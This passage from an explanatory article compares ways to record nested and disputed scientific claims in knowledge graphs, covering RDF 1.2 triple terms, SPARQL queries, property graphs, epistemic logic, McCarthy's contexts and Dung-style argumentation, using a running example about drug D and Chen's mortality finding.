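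The standard was still unfinished months later. According to its minutes for 30 July, W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026) had "a long list of open items" to settle before other parts of the standard could become candidates. In October, *Translating RDF 1.2 Graphs to Property Graphs* (Jakubowski, Tomaszuk and colleagues, 2026) still described RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation. Anyone starting a graph now can use the new format, but should check whether their database supports it.

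### The drug D sentence in two formats

The sentence from the first section was that Rao finds unconvincing Ortiz's argument that confounding may explain Chen's finding that drug D lowers mortality. In standard reification, it could look like this:

```
:Finding1   rdf:type       rdf:Statement .
:Finding1   rdf:subject    :drugD .
:Finding1   rdf:predicate  :lowers .
:Finding1   rdf:object     :mortality .
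:Chen       :finds         :Finding1 .

:Argument1  rdf:type       rdf:Statement .
:Argument1  rdf:subject    :confounding .
:Argument1  rdf:predicate  :explains .
:Argument1  rdf:object     :Finding1 .
:Argument1  :hedge         "may" .
:Argument1  :disputes      :Finding1 .
:Ortiz      :argues        :Argument1 .

:Rao        :findsUnconvincing  :Argument1 .
```

Each line is one triple, so there are 13. Names that start with "rdf:" come from the standard, and the designer of the graph would have to define the others. RDF 1.2 needs only seven triples:

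```
:Finding1   rdf:reifies  <<( :drugD :lowers :mortality )>> .
:Chen       :finds       :Finding1 .

:Argument1  rdf:reifies  <<( :confounding :explains :Finding1 )>> .
:Argument1  :hedge       "may" .
:Argument1  :disputes    :Finding1 .
:Ortiz      :argues      :Argument1 .

:Rao        :findsUnconvincing  :Argument1 .
```

The two formats differ only in how they represent the two statements that the graph mentions without asserting: that drug D lowers mortality, and that confounding explains Chen's finding. Each statement takes four triples in the old format and one in the new. The other five triples are the same in both formats and assert that Chen, Ortiz and Rao hold these positions, which is what the sentence reports.

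In the encoding, Ortiz's argument points to Finding 1, not to the proposition that drug D lowers mortality. This is because confounding might explain why Chen got that result but could not explain why the drug works.

The graph includes a "disputes" link because "explains" doesn't show whether an explanation supports a claim or challenges it. A biologist might argue that reduced inflammation explains Chen's finding, which would support the claim about drug D. A program that treated every explanation as an objection would wrongly count the biologist as a critic.

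SPARQL is W3C's query language for RDF. Champin, Franconi and colleagues (2025), in *Triple terms and reification in SPARQL*, show how version 1.2 of the language can search inside triple terms. This query asks who disputes Chen's finding:

```
SELECT ?who WHERE {
  :Chen      :finds       ?finding .
  ?finding   rdf:reifies  <<( :drugD :lowers :mortality )>> .
  ?argument  :disputes    ?finding .
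  ?who       :argues      ?argument .
}
```

Words that start with a question mark are blanks for the program to fill in. It looks for something Chen found, checks that it is the finding about drug D, looks for an argument that disputes it, and returns whoever made the argument, which is Ortiz. Rao does not appear because Rao objects to Ortiz's argument, not to the finding. Adding the line `?critic :findsUnconvincing ?argument` and asking for `?critic` as well would return Rao.

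With standard reification, the second line of the query becomes four lines, which makes the whole query seven lines long. In either format, a plain query for what drug D lowers returns nothing, because neither graph asserts that drug D lowers anything.

The two formats can coexist in a database, but Champin and colleagues note that neither entails the other. A query written for RDF 1.2 will therefore miss claims recorded in the old format unless the database converts them.

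### Property graphs

Many companies use property graphs instead of RDF. Neo4j is a well-known example of a database that stores them. In a property graph, links can have attributes, so a source or a date can go directly on the link:

- drug D —lowers {source: "Chen 2021", status: "disputed"}→ mortality

This is easier to read than any of the RDF versions and works well for simple annotations. However, Jakubowski and colleagues identify several mismatches with RDF 1.2 that matter for nested claims.

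The most serious limit is that a link can only connect nodes, not other links, so Ortiz's argument has nothing to point to. Someone could write "Ortiz" in an attribute, but attributes hold plain values, so the word would not be connected to the node for Ortiz. *ProGS* (2021) illustrates this limit with Wikidata's data on award nominations. An attribute can hold the date of a nomination, but not the work that earned it, because the work is itself an item.

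A property graph also has no built-in way to mention a link without asserting it. The designer can add an attribute such as "asserted: false", but a query that does not check the attribute will return the link as if it were a fact.

The usual solution is to make each claim a node. Jakubowski and colleagues compare three ways to translate RDF 1.2 into a property graph:

- **Structural** turns each triple term into a node. It can translate any RDF 1.2 graph without loss, including triple terms inside other triple terms.
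- **Direct** turns each triple term into a link marked as asserted or not, and keeps the reifiers as nodes. It does not accept triple terms inside other triple terms.
- **Fold** removes the reifiers and stores what the graph says about them as attributes of the link. It is the most compact but loses the identity of each reifier.

The Direct translation would preserve the drug D graph, because the graph's second triple term contains Finding 1, which is a reifier and therefore a node, rather than another triple term. Fold would not accept the graph, because it allows reifiers only as subjects. Finding 1 is the object of Chen's triple and of the "disputes" triple, and Argument 1 is the object of Ortiz's and Rao's. In the paper's tests, running time grew in proportion to graph size for all three methods, and Structural's greater generality did not make it slower. A team that already uses a property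 graph can therefore store nested claims without changing databases, as long as it does not put the claims in link attributes.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows how many triples each RDF method needs for the drug D sentence, including the "disputes" link. The count for relation nodes depends on the design.

| Method | Triples | Does the graph assert that drug D lowers mortality? | Main objection |
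|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | 13 | No | Bulky to store and query |
| Relation nodes | About 10 | Depends on the names of the links | Breaks programs that expect a direct link |
| Singleton properties | 9 | Yes, with the added rule | Creates a new relation for every statement |
| Named graphs | 7 | The standard does not settle it | Readers need to know what the names mean |
| RDF-star | 5 | Yes in the original version, no since 2021 | Mixes up separate findings of the same thing |
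| RDF 1.2 | 7 | No, unless someone also enters it separately | Unfinished, and "reifies" is vague |

The number of triples is only a rough measure of overhead, because databases store triples differently. At the July working group meeting, a participant who had implemented RDF 1.2 reported that unasserted triples also need an index, and that they had ended up storing those triples with their reifiers.

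Some query tools accept several of these formats. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for calculating the probability of each query answer from the probabilities of individual triples. The method works with standard reification, named graphs and RDF-star, so a team that wants these probabilities can choose among the three formats for other reasons.

All the RDF methods can represent claims about claims to any depth, because each gives the statement an identifier or lets it be part of another triple. RDF 1.2 can also record who interpreted a claim. Suppose a curator reads Chen's paper and enters the triple (Finding 1, reifies, (drug D, lowers, mortality)). That triple can become a triple term, with a reifier attributed to the curator. If Chen later says that the paper claimed only a lower risk of heart attacks, the maintainers will know whose reading to correct.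 Champin and colleagues give a similar example with a laboratory technician.

The choice of method matters more when a claim takes several triples. Chen's full finding is that drug D lowers mortality in patients over 65 who take 10 mg a day. As a relation node, this might take five triples, for the drug, outcome, direction, age group and dose. The methods then compare as follows:

- **Standard reification** needs 20 triples to describe the five, and another five to connect them to a node for the whole finding.
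- **Named graphs** need only the original five, each with the same name attached.
- **RDF 1.2** needs five "reifies" triples that share a reifier.

The gap grows with the size of the claim. In an example from Vogt and colleagues, recording how someone weighed an object takes more than 20 triples. By their count, referring to the whole record through standard reification would take more than 80 additional triples, excluding "type" triples. They recommend named graphs for such cases.

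RDF 1.2 is almost as compact as named graphs here, but its meaning is less clear. W3C allows one reifier to cover several propositions, and gives the example of a situation that could stem from different propositions. It does not specify that the reifier stands for all of them combined. A program reading Chen's five triples would need to be told that Chen claims the whole combination, not five separate things.

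Rupp and colleagues suggest using RDF-star for remarks about single triples and named graphs for remarks that apply to many triples. The same division would work with RDF 1.2. A short claim such as "confounding explains Finding 1" could have a reifier, while a claim with a dose, an age group and a method could have a named graph. The designer would have to document that these named graphs contain claims, not facts, and every query for objections would have to check both reifiers and named graphs.

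## What may be inferred from a statement that someone else makes?

A graph can store Chen's finding that drug D lowers mortality without asserting that it does, but a program also needs rules for what it may infer from the finding. These rules may have to cover whether the finding applies to the same drug under another name, whether anyone may now assert that the drug works, what a "not" or a "may" applies to, and whether Chen is committed to everything that follows from the claim. If any of these rules is wrong, the program can attribute a claim to someone who never made it or treat a claim as a fact.

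### Can a program swap two names for the same drug?

Suppose Chen reported that drug D lowers mortality, and chemists then discover that drug D is the same substance as compound X, which another company developed separately. A doctor looking for evidence on compound X would want Chen's result to be included. But suppose Chen, not knowing that the two were the same, had also reported that compound X does not lower mortality. If a program swaps the names, it will list Chen as reporting both that drug D lowers mortality and that it does not. The conflict between the results is worth finding, but Chen never wrote that drug D does not lower mortality.

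*Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Quine, 1956) gives a similar example. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and believes that this man is a spy. Ralph also knows of a respected gray-haired man, whom he once saw at the beach, and does not believe that this man is a spy. They are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. If the two descriptions were interchangeable, Ralph would both believe and not believe that Ortcutt is a spy. Quine therefore calls "believes that" referentially opaque, meaning that a true report can become false when an expression after "believes that" is replaced with another expression for the same thing.

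Quine uses a different construction to talk about Ortcutt himself: Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy. This relates Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy, and it stays true whatever anyone calls Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, but Quine does not combine the two beliefs into a belief that Ortcutt both is and is not a spy.

For drug D, the two constructions are:

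- Chen reported that drug D lowers mortality.
- Chen reported of drug D that it lowers mortality.

Only the "of" version lets a program replace drug D with compound X. It suits the doctor, while the "that" version suits someone who wants to know what Chen wrote.

Gottlob Frege offered an explanation for opacity in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates it with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but not that Clark Kent is. In Frege's view, a name in a report of someone's belief refers to a way of thinking of the person named, not to the person. One objection is that a single report can cover many people's beliefs. Someone who writes that twelve research groups believe drug D lowers mortality need not know how each group thinks of the drug.

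RDF 1.2 always allows the swap. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), an interpretation I maps each name in a triple term to the thing it stands for. A second mapping, IT, then takes those three things to a proposition:

I(drug D, lowers, mortality) = IT(I(drug D), I(lowers), I(mortality))

If drug D and compound X are the same thing, then I(drug D) = I(compound X), and the two triple terms denote the same proposition. To infer this, a program needs the identity as input, usually as an "owl:sameAs" link, and must apply the rules for that link. In an example from Champin and colleagues, Richard has two identifiers. Once a "sameAs" link connects them, anything that reifies his marriage under one identifier also reifies it under the other.

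A designer cannot disable this for reports alone, because W3C does not let extensions of RDF interpret the same identifier differently in different places. Peter Patel-Schneider, an editor of the specification, had drafted several alternatives, and in *Semantics* he used Lois and Superman to compare designs that would have made triple terms partly or fully opaque. W3C chose a transparent design, so a graph that needs both constructions can store Chen's exact words next to the triple term as text, which does not change when identifiers are swapped.

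### Does "showed" allow a graph to assert the claim?

Suppose Diaz writes that Chen showed that drug D lowers mortality. "Showed" is factive here, meaning that if Chen showed it, it is true, whereas "claimed" would not imply this.

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, makes a similar distinction. Its principle T states that if someone knows that p, then p is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), T is broadly accepted for knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book became the field's foundational text, held that the defining difference between belief and knowledge is that T fails for belief.

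It might seem that a program could therefore assert any claim that follows "showed". But the verb was Diaz's choice, so the program should reason like this:

1. Diaz writes that Chen showed that drug D lowers mortality.
2. Whatever someone has shown is true, so Diaz is committed to the claim that drug D lowers mortality.
3. The graph can record that Diaz accepts the claim. It can assert the claim only if its maintainers also accept what Diaz wrote.

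The same goes for "we show that" in Chen's own abstract. A factive verb is good evidence of what the writer accepts, but much weaker evidence of what is true. A program that asserts the triple (Chen, showed, Finding 1) adopts Diaz's judgment of the finding. It would be safer to enter (Chen, reported, Finding 1) and record separately that Diaz accepts the finding. RDF attaches no special meaning to "showed", so software can infer nothing from the verb unless a designer adds a rule.

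Asserting someone's claim as fact is also hard to undo. W3C requires every extension of RDF to be monotonic, so adding triples never removes a conclusion. If a graph's maintainers assert that drug D lowers mortality and later add that Chen has retracted the paper, the graph still entails that D lowers mortality. Someone has to delete the triple and any stored inferences drawn from it.

### What do "not" and "may" apply to?

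"Drug D was not shown to reduce mortality" and "drug D was shown not to reduce mortality" use almost the same words but mean different things. Suppose that in a trial, 95 of 1,000 patients given drug D die, compared with 100 of 1,000 untreated patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 27% reduction in the risk of death to a 24% increase, so the trial has shown neither that the drug reduces mortality nor that it doesn't. If each group had 100,000 patients, with 9,990 deaths among the treated and 10,000 among the untreated, the interval would exclude any change of more than about 3%, which would come close to showing that the drug does not reduce mortality.

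The small trial did not show that drug D reduces mortality, whereas the large one showed, roughly, that it does not. If S stands for "the trial showed that", p for "drug D reduces mortality" and ¬ for "not", the first result is ¬Sp and the second is S¬p. Since only true things can be shown, S¬p implies ¬Sp, but ¬Sp does not imply S¬p. Quine warns against similarly confusing not believing that someone is a spy with believing that he is not.

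RDF has no "not". A basic RDF program treats "lowers" and "does not lower" as two unrelated relations, so a graph that contains both is consistent. A missing triple means "unknown", so leaving out the "showed" triple does not record ¬Sp. A graph therefore needs an explicit relation such as "failed to show" to distinguish an inconclusive trial from one that nobody has entered.

Hedges have scope as well. "Ortiz argues that confounding may explain Chen's finding" attributes a cautious argument to Ortiz. "Ortiz may have argued that confounding explains Chen's finding" attributes a bold argument, and the person reporting it is unsure whether Ortiz made it. The earlier encoding, which attached "may" to Argument 1, fits the cautious version. For the uncertain report, the hedge has to move outward:

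```
:Argument1  rdf:reifies  <<( :confounding :explains :Finding1 )>> .
:Report1    rdf:reifies  <<( :Ortiz :argues :Argument1 )>> .
:Report1    :hedge       "may" .
```

The graph must then leave out the plain triple (Ortiz, argues, Argument 1), or it would assert what the reporter was unsure about.

The word "some" causes similar trouble. Quine points out that most people believe there are spies without believing that any particular person is one. In genetics, Chen might report from a study of twins that some variant raises the risk of a disease, without identifying the variant. RDF can represent an unnamed thing with a blank node, but W3C's rules apply a blank node to the graph as a whole, even if it occurs inside a triple term. The triple term would therefore mean that there is a particular variant that Chen reported to raise the risk. To record the weaker claim, the designer needs a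 different relation, such as "has a genetic cause", or plain text.

Critics have also objected that Quine permits the step from "believes that" to "believes of", which might turn a general belief into one about a particular thing. Crawford (2008), in an article also called *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, replies that the objection depends largely on treating two of Quine's distinctions as one. Even if Crawford is right, there is good reason not to build the step into a program. If Chen writes that whichever variant has the largest effect raises the risk, listing Chen as a source on that specific variant would be misleading.

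### Is Chen committed to everything that follows?

Suppose Chen claims in a paper that drug D works only by blocking enzyme E, and mentions elsewhere in the paper that people with gene variant V have no enzyme E. It follows that drug D does not work in people with variant V, but did Chen claim that?

Most systems of epistemic logic imply that anyone who knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them. Critics call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* notes that every agent then knows every tautology, however long. Hintikka himself wrote in 1962 that one may not infer that someone knows q just because q follows from something they know, since they may not have noticed that it follows. He suggested calling q "defensible" and its denial "indefensible" given what the person knows. Critics disliked the term "indefensible" because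 it seems to blame people for the limits of their reasoning.

A claim graph could reasonably record "stated by Chen" and "follows from Chen's claims" as separate relations. A program should not quote Chen as the source of the conclusion about variant V, but the conclusion is still useful because someone could test it, and a failed test would count against one of Chen's premises.

Attributing every logical consequence of a person's claims to that person is dangerous when the claims contradict each other. Suppose Chen reported that drug D lowers mortality and that compound X does not. Once a program treats D and X as the same substance, Chen's claims are inconsistent, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A program that attributed all the consequences to Chen would list Chen as claiming every possible statement, including ones unrelated to the drug. W3C gives a related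 warning that although an inconsistent RDF graph entails every other graph, this does not make it acceptable to draw those conclusions. Grouping claims by paper instead of by person would help, since researchers also contradict their earlier work when they change their minds.

### Epistemic logic

Hintikka represents an attitude by the possible worlds compatible with it. He developed this approach for knowledge and belief, but later wrote that attributing any attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. The approach can therefore be applied to claims.

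With two questions about drug D, there are four possible worlds:

| World | Does drug D lower mortality? | Does confounding explain Chen's result? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes |
| w2 | Yes | No |
| w3 | No | Yes |
| w4 | No | No |

In w1 the drug works, but Chen's data looked good for another reason. If Chen's paper claims that the drug works and does not discuss confounding, it is compatible with w1 and w2. Someone counts as claiming a statement if it is true in every world compatible with their claims. This gives the following results:

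- Chen claims that drug D lowers mortality, because it does so in both w1 and w2.
- Chen does not claim that confounding explains the result, because it doesn't in w2.
- Chen does not claim that confounding fails to explain the result either, because it does in w1.

Suppose that w3 is the actual world, so the drug does not work. Chen still claims that it does, because the drug works in w1 and w2, the only worlds compatible with Chen's claim. To represent "showed" instead of "claimed", the logic also requires the actual world to be one of the compatible worlds. Any statement that is true in all the compatible worlds is then true in the actual world, which is principle T. So in w3, where the drug does not work, Chen could not have shown that it does.

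Representing Ortiz's "may" requires a different kind of operator, E, meaning "the evidence shows that". Let q stand for "confounding explains Chen's result". Ortiz claims ¬E¬q, that the evidence does not rule out confounding. Requiring only that Ortiz's claims be compatible with q would be too weak, because Chen's claims are also compatible with q, and Chen never discussed confounding. Rao does not accept Ortiz's claim, but finding an argument unconvincing is different from claiming E¬q, that the evidence does rule out confounding. The logic also can't express part of what Rao means, because its operators apply to propositions and Rao is criticising an argument.

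The basic version treats "drug D lowers mortality" and "compound X lowers mortality" as separate units with no internal structure, so it never swaps the names by accident. But it does assume logical omniscience. Any consequence of Chen's claims is true in every world where those claims are true, so Chen counts as claiming it too. Hintikka and others later added "impossible" worlds, such as one where both of Chen's statements about enzyme E are true but drug D still works in people with variant V. Chen then no longer counts as claiming that the drug doesn't work in those people, but someone has to decide which impossible worlds to include.

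The computation required rises quickly. Twenty independent claims allow 2²⁰ worlds, or more than a million, though a program does not always have to list them. Under some common rules for knowledge, checking whether a set of formulas is consistent is NP-complete for one holder, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. With two or more holders, it becomes PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Checking whether one RDF graph entails another can be much simpler. If the second graph has no blank nodes and no extra rules apply, a program only has to check that the first graph contains all of the second graph's triples. RDF entailment takes less computation partly because it involves so little reasoning about what is inside a triple term.

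The modelling also takes a lot of work. Someone has to choose which principles apply to each verb, and the standard logic uses a list of basic statements fixed in advance, but new papers keep adding claims.

### McCarthy's contexts

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed treating contexts as objects that a program can reason about. His basic formula, ist(c, p), means that statement p is true in context c. For example, he writes in *Notes on Formalizing Context* that Holmes is a detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a Supreme Court justice in the context of US legal history.

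A program can enter a context, reason inside it, and leave again. With Chen's paper as the context, the argument about variant V looks like this:

1. ist(Chen 2021, drug D works only by blocking enzyme E)
2. ist(Chen 2021, people with variant V have no enzyme E)
3. The program enters the context and treats both statements as plain facts.
4. It concludes that drug D does not work in people with variant V.
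5. It leaves the context and records ist(Chen 2021, drug D does not work in people with variant V).

The last line means that the conclusion holds in the context of the paper, not that Chen wrote it. As with epistemic logic, a program needs a separate record to determine what Chen wrote.

Lifting rules move statements from one context to another and can translate them. McCarthy's example is two databases of jet engine prices, one from General Electric and one from the Air Force, whose prices are based on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. A program that compares them needs a third context in which every price comes with its assumptions. The same method works for drug trials. "Drug D lowers mortality" might appear in both Chen's and Diaz's papers, but lifting would add the age group and dose tested in each trial.

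Lifting rules can have exceptions. A graph's maintainers might adopt the rule that if p is true in the context of a published trial, and nobody has recorded an exception, then p is true in the outer context. If they record Ortiz's objection as an exception, the program will lift Diaz's finding but not Chen's. If someone later finds a flaw in Diaz's trial, adding another exception will remove Diaz's finding from the outer context. RDF cannot do this because it is monotonic, which means that adding statements never removes a conclusion. McCarthy also suggests that the outer context should store the reasons for each belief, so that a program can identify which beliefs to reconsider.

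The other problems have fairly natural solutions here:

- **Substitution:** the identity of drug D and compound X holds inside Chen's context only if a rule puts it there.
- **Commitment:** "showed" corresponds to a lifting rule with no exceptions, and "claimed" to having no rule at all.
- **Scope:** ¬ist(c, p) means that p is not true in the context, while ist(c, ¬p) means that its negation is.

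Contexts can also be nested. If Rao writes that Ortiz considers confounding the explanation, a program can record ist(Rao 2025, ist(Ortiz 2023, confounding explains Chen's finding)). It can then compare this record with Ortiz's own paper and detect that Rao left out Ortiz's "may".

Reasoning about contexts takes less computation than reasoning in epistemic logic with several holders, at least when exceptions aren't allowed. Checking consistency in the basic logic of contexts is NP-complete. In *Contextual Reasoning*, Roelofsen (2004) shows how to translate such problems into propositional satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. Fast solvers exist for this task. The logic in *A decidable multi-modal logic of context* (1997) permits nesting to any depth and still guarantees an answer in finite time.

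Most of the effort goes into writing the rules. *Propositional Logic of Context* (Buvac and Mason, 1993) gives each context its own vocabulary, so someone has to work out how the vocabularies correspond. Translating directly between 1,000 papers could require rules for 999,000 ordered pairs. McCarthy instead proposes lifting everything into one shared context, which would need at most 1,000 sets of rules, and fewer if papers share conventions. He calls these proposals tentative and does not settle on a single formal language. They have had some practical use, since his colleague R. V. Guha built contexts into Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge.

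### Claims about themselves

Once claims have identifiers, they can refer to each other in a loop. This is usually harmless, as when Ortiz and Rao each publish a paper disputing the other's. It becomes a problem when a claim's truth depends on itself. Imagine two papers:

- The main claim of paper A is that the main claim of paper B is true.
- The main claim of paper B is that the main claim of paper A is false.

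If A's claim is true, then so is B's, which makes A's false. If A's claim is false, then B's is not true, so A's is not false. Neither claim mentions itself, so a program that checked them one at a time would not detect the contradiction.

A graph can safely store both claims with their holders. The paradox arises only if we add the rule that a claim is true if and only if what it states is the case. Applying this seemingly obvious rule to both papers produces a contradiction, from which any statement can be derived. McCarthy mentions such rules, which he calls reflexion principles, because a program needs them to step outside its outermost context and examine its own beliefs. He thinks this would require a different logic.

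RDF 1.2 has no such rule, so the paradox does not arise. W3C acknowledges that some interpretations contain propositions about themselves, such as "the barber denies this proposition". It left them in because excluding them would not change what follows under RDF's own rules. It cautions that excluding them might change what follows if a graph also uses "owl:sameAs", the link that lets a program swap drug D for compound X.

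Designers who want a graph to promote claims automatically can arrange statements in levels, a solution from the logician Alfred Tarski. Claims about the world, such as Chen's, go at the bottom, and a claim that another claim is true or false must go at a higher level than that other claim. Papers A and B would each have to be above the other, so neither gets a level, and the program never applies the truth rule to them.

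## How should a graph record a disputed finding?

Suppose three researchers object to Chen's finding that drug D lowers mortality. One reports a large trial in which the drug made no difference. Another discovers that Chen's hospital listed some deaths under the wrong treatment. The third, Ortiz, accepts the data but argues that confounding may explain them. A graph could link all three objections to Chen's finding with the same "disputes" relation, but this would hide the fact that only the first is evidence that the drug doesn't work, while the others are reasons to doubt that Chen's study shows it does.

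### What an objection can attack

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock calls reasoning defeasible if the premises support the conclusion but new information could still overturn it. This can happen in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, which may still be true.

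In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all of them are, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon then says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony but is no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

Ortiz's objection is undercutting. It resembles another of Pollock's examples, which Prakken and Horty describe in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. An object that looks red is usually red, but if red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red. Likewise, if doctors gave drug D mostly to patients with mild disease, the low death rate in Chen's data is no longer a good reason to think the drug works, although the drug may still work.

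Rebuttal runs in both directions. The large trial and Chen's data each give a reason to doubt the conclusion drawn from the other. Undercutting usually runs one way. For example, Chen's finding gives no reason to doubt that doctors favoured the milder cases.

The misrecorded deaths are a problem with the evidence itself. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, distinguish such attacks on premises from attacks on inferences and on conclusions. They add that nobody can reasonably attack a deductively valid inference. Chen stated that drug D works only by blocking enzyme E and that people with gene variant V have no enzyme E. It follows that the drug does not work in those people, so anyone who thinks it does has to dispute one of the two statements.

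To keep these objections apart, a graph needs separate nodes for the data, the claim and the step between them:

```
:Step1       :from       :ChenData .
:Step1       :to         :Finding1 .
:LargeTrial  :rebuts     :Finding1 .
:Audit       :disputes   :ChenData .
:Argument1   :undercuts  :Step1 .
```

The earlier encoding of the drug D sentence linked Ortiz's argument directly to Finding 1. That was enough to find Ortiz, but it did not show what kind of objection Ortiz had.

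*GroundWork* (2026), which describes a graph for analysing collections of documents, uses a single "rebuts" link for all three targets. A program can still tell the objections apart by checking what each link points to. But this use of "rebuts" is broader than Pollock's, so anyone merging two graphs should check what the label means in each.

### Which arguments survive?

Once a graph contains attacks, a program can calculate which arguments survive them. The usual starting point is Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung ignores what is inside an argument and considers only which arguments attack which. For the drug D sentence, this gives a set of arguments and a list of attacks:

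AR = {Chen, Ortiz, Rao}

attacks = {(Rao, Ortiz), (Ortiz, Chen)}

A set S defends an argument if S contains an attacker for each of that argument's attackers. Let F(S) be all the arguments that S defends. The grounded extension, or grounded set, is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) sets out the calculation, which starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

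1. E₀ = ∅.
2. E₁ = {Rao}, because nobody attacks Rao's argument.
3. E₂ = {Rao, Chen}, because Rao attacks Ortiz, who is Chen's only attacker.
4. E₃ = {Rao, Chen}, so the calculation stops.

Chen's argument survives because Rao has answered the only objection to it. The result changes as the debate goes on:

| State of the debate | Grounded set |
|---|---|
| Rao attacks Ortiz, who attacks Chen | Rao, Chen |
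| Nobody has answered Ortiz | Ortiz |
| Ortiz publishes a reply to Rao | Ortiz's reply, Ortiz |
| Rao answers that reply | Rao's answer, Rao, Chen |

Dung sums up the principle with an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best."

Suppose instead that Ortiz's original argument contains a reason to reject Rao's, so that the two attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Here there are two, {Rao, Chen} and {Ortiz}, one for each side of the debate. Pollock recommends caution in such cases. If one reliable person says it is raining and another says it is not, we should not form a belief about the weather until we learn more.

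*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies the grounded method to scientific review in a system called Lara. In one of its examples, a reviewer objects that a study compared two methods under different conditions, and the author shows that the reviewer had consulted an outdated protocol. This has the same structure as the drug D dispute. Lara accepts an attack only if its declared rules allow it. Without such rules, a statement that gives no reason, such as "Rao finds the argument unconvincing", could defeat a careful argument.

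Chen's argument being in the grounded set means only that the graph contains no unanswered objection to it, so its conclusion could still be false. The calculation treats an objection that nobody has entered as nonexistent, whereas a knowledge graph normally treats missing links as unknown. If a curator overlooked Ortiz's paper, Chen's argument would stay in the set by default. Storing the result as plain triples is also unwise, since the next reply could reverse it.

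### Strength and number of studies

Dung's basic method doesn't account for the strength of an argument or the number of studies that support a claim. If ten good trials find that drug D lowers mortality and one poor trial finds that it doesn't, the poor trial and each of the ten rebut each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. The result would be the same with one trial on each side.

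Modgil and Prakken let users rank arguments, so that a rebuttal fails if its target ranks higher. If the maintainers rank the ten good trials above the poor one, the poor trial's rebuttal fails against all ten.

Another approach gives each argument a number. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes an argument's initial strength as how credible or important it is before anyone considers the others. Supporting arguments then raise the strength and attacking arguments lower it. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several rules for this. A very simple one would subtract the final strength of each attacker. Suppose that Chen starts at 0.6, Ortiz at 0.5 and Rao at 0.2:

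- Without Rao, Chen ends at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- With Rao, Ortiz falls to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so Chen ends at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Rao's weak objection therefore helps Chen a little, whereas in Dung's method it would restore Chen's argument completely. The smaller effect seems more realistic, but someone has to choose the rule and assign each paper a strength, and one curator could easily give Ortiz 0.3 and another 0.7.

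### Passing doubt along links

A dispute about one claim can also weaken others that depend on it. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to calculate this effect for a whole paper. A language model first turns the paper into a graph of up to 16 nodes, such as hypotheses, methods, results and conclusions, with links showing which nodes depend on which. AI agents then search the web and score each node from 0 to 1 on six measures, including the credibility of its sources and the rigour of its methods.

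Trust then passes along the links. Each node contributes its trust score multiplied by the confidence in the link (leaving out an adjustable exponent). Suppose a conclusion depends on two results with trust scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and both links have a confidence of 0.8. The contributions are 0.72 and 0.24. The program can take the minimum, 0.24, or the average, 0.48, and combine it with the conclusion's own score. The minimum makes sense if the conclusion needs both results. If either result would be enough, even the average is too low.

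Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the program on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that they had labelled good, neutral or bad. With their preferred settings, a good paper scored higher than a bad one about 76% of the time (AUROC 0.759), compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between scores and labels was 0.395. They chose those settings using the same 104 papers, so the program would probably do worse on new ones. Further tuning raised the AUROC only to 0.766 and showed signs of overfitting.

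The test included no comparison with other methods, so asking a language model to grade each paper directly might have worked just as well. It also graded whole papers and did not check whether doubt about a particular node carried over to the right conclusions. The program used GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, small models that newer ones now outperform, and it took a median of 65 minutes and cost about $0.15 per paper.

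*Methodology*, the documentation for a set of claim graphs of neuroscience papers, uses link types instead of scores. "A requires B" means that A would be invalid if B were false, while "A supports B" means only that A is evidence for B. When a claim fails to reproduce, the failure passes to every claim that requires it.

Chen's and Diaz's findings both support the general claim that drug D lowers mortality. Chen's finding depends on the hospital having recorded deaths correctly. If an audit shows that the death records are wrong, Chen's finding loses its basis, but Diaz's finding still supports the general claim.

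The graphs cover 12 manuscripts, two of them versions of the same paper, and contain 310 claims with 148 "requires" links. *Methodology* reports no test of whether passing failures along these links gives sensible results. It does report attempts to reproduce about 27 claims from seven papers, using the original data and code. Only about 14 of these claims were checked with a live run. For the rest, the scripts reused values from earlier sessions because a download had failed or a program had run too long, yet the log still marked them "PASS". Someone who reads only the log would therefore mistake a claim about an earlier session for one about the current session.

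Two reproductions did not match the published results. One paper had reported a brain signal in a network involved in fear, but in the reproduction the signal appeared at the back of the visual cortex. In the other reproduction, two groups of neurons differed in the expected direction, but with p = 0.166 instead of the published p < 0.001. The second result shows why a program should not treat every failed reproduction as proof that a claim is false. Flagging the dependent claims for review would be safer than marking them invalid.

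### When repetition looks like evidence

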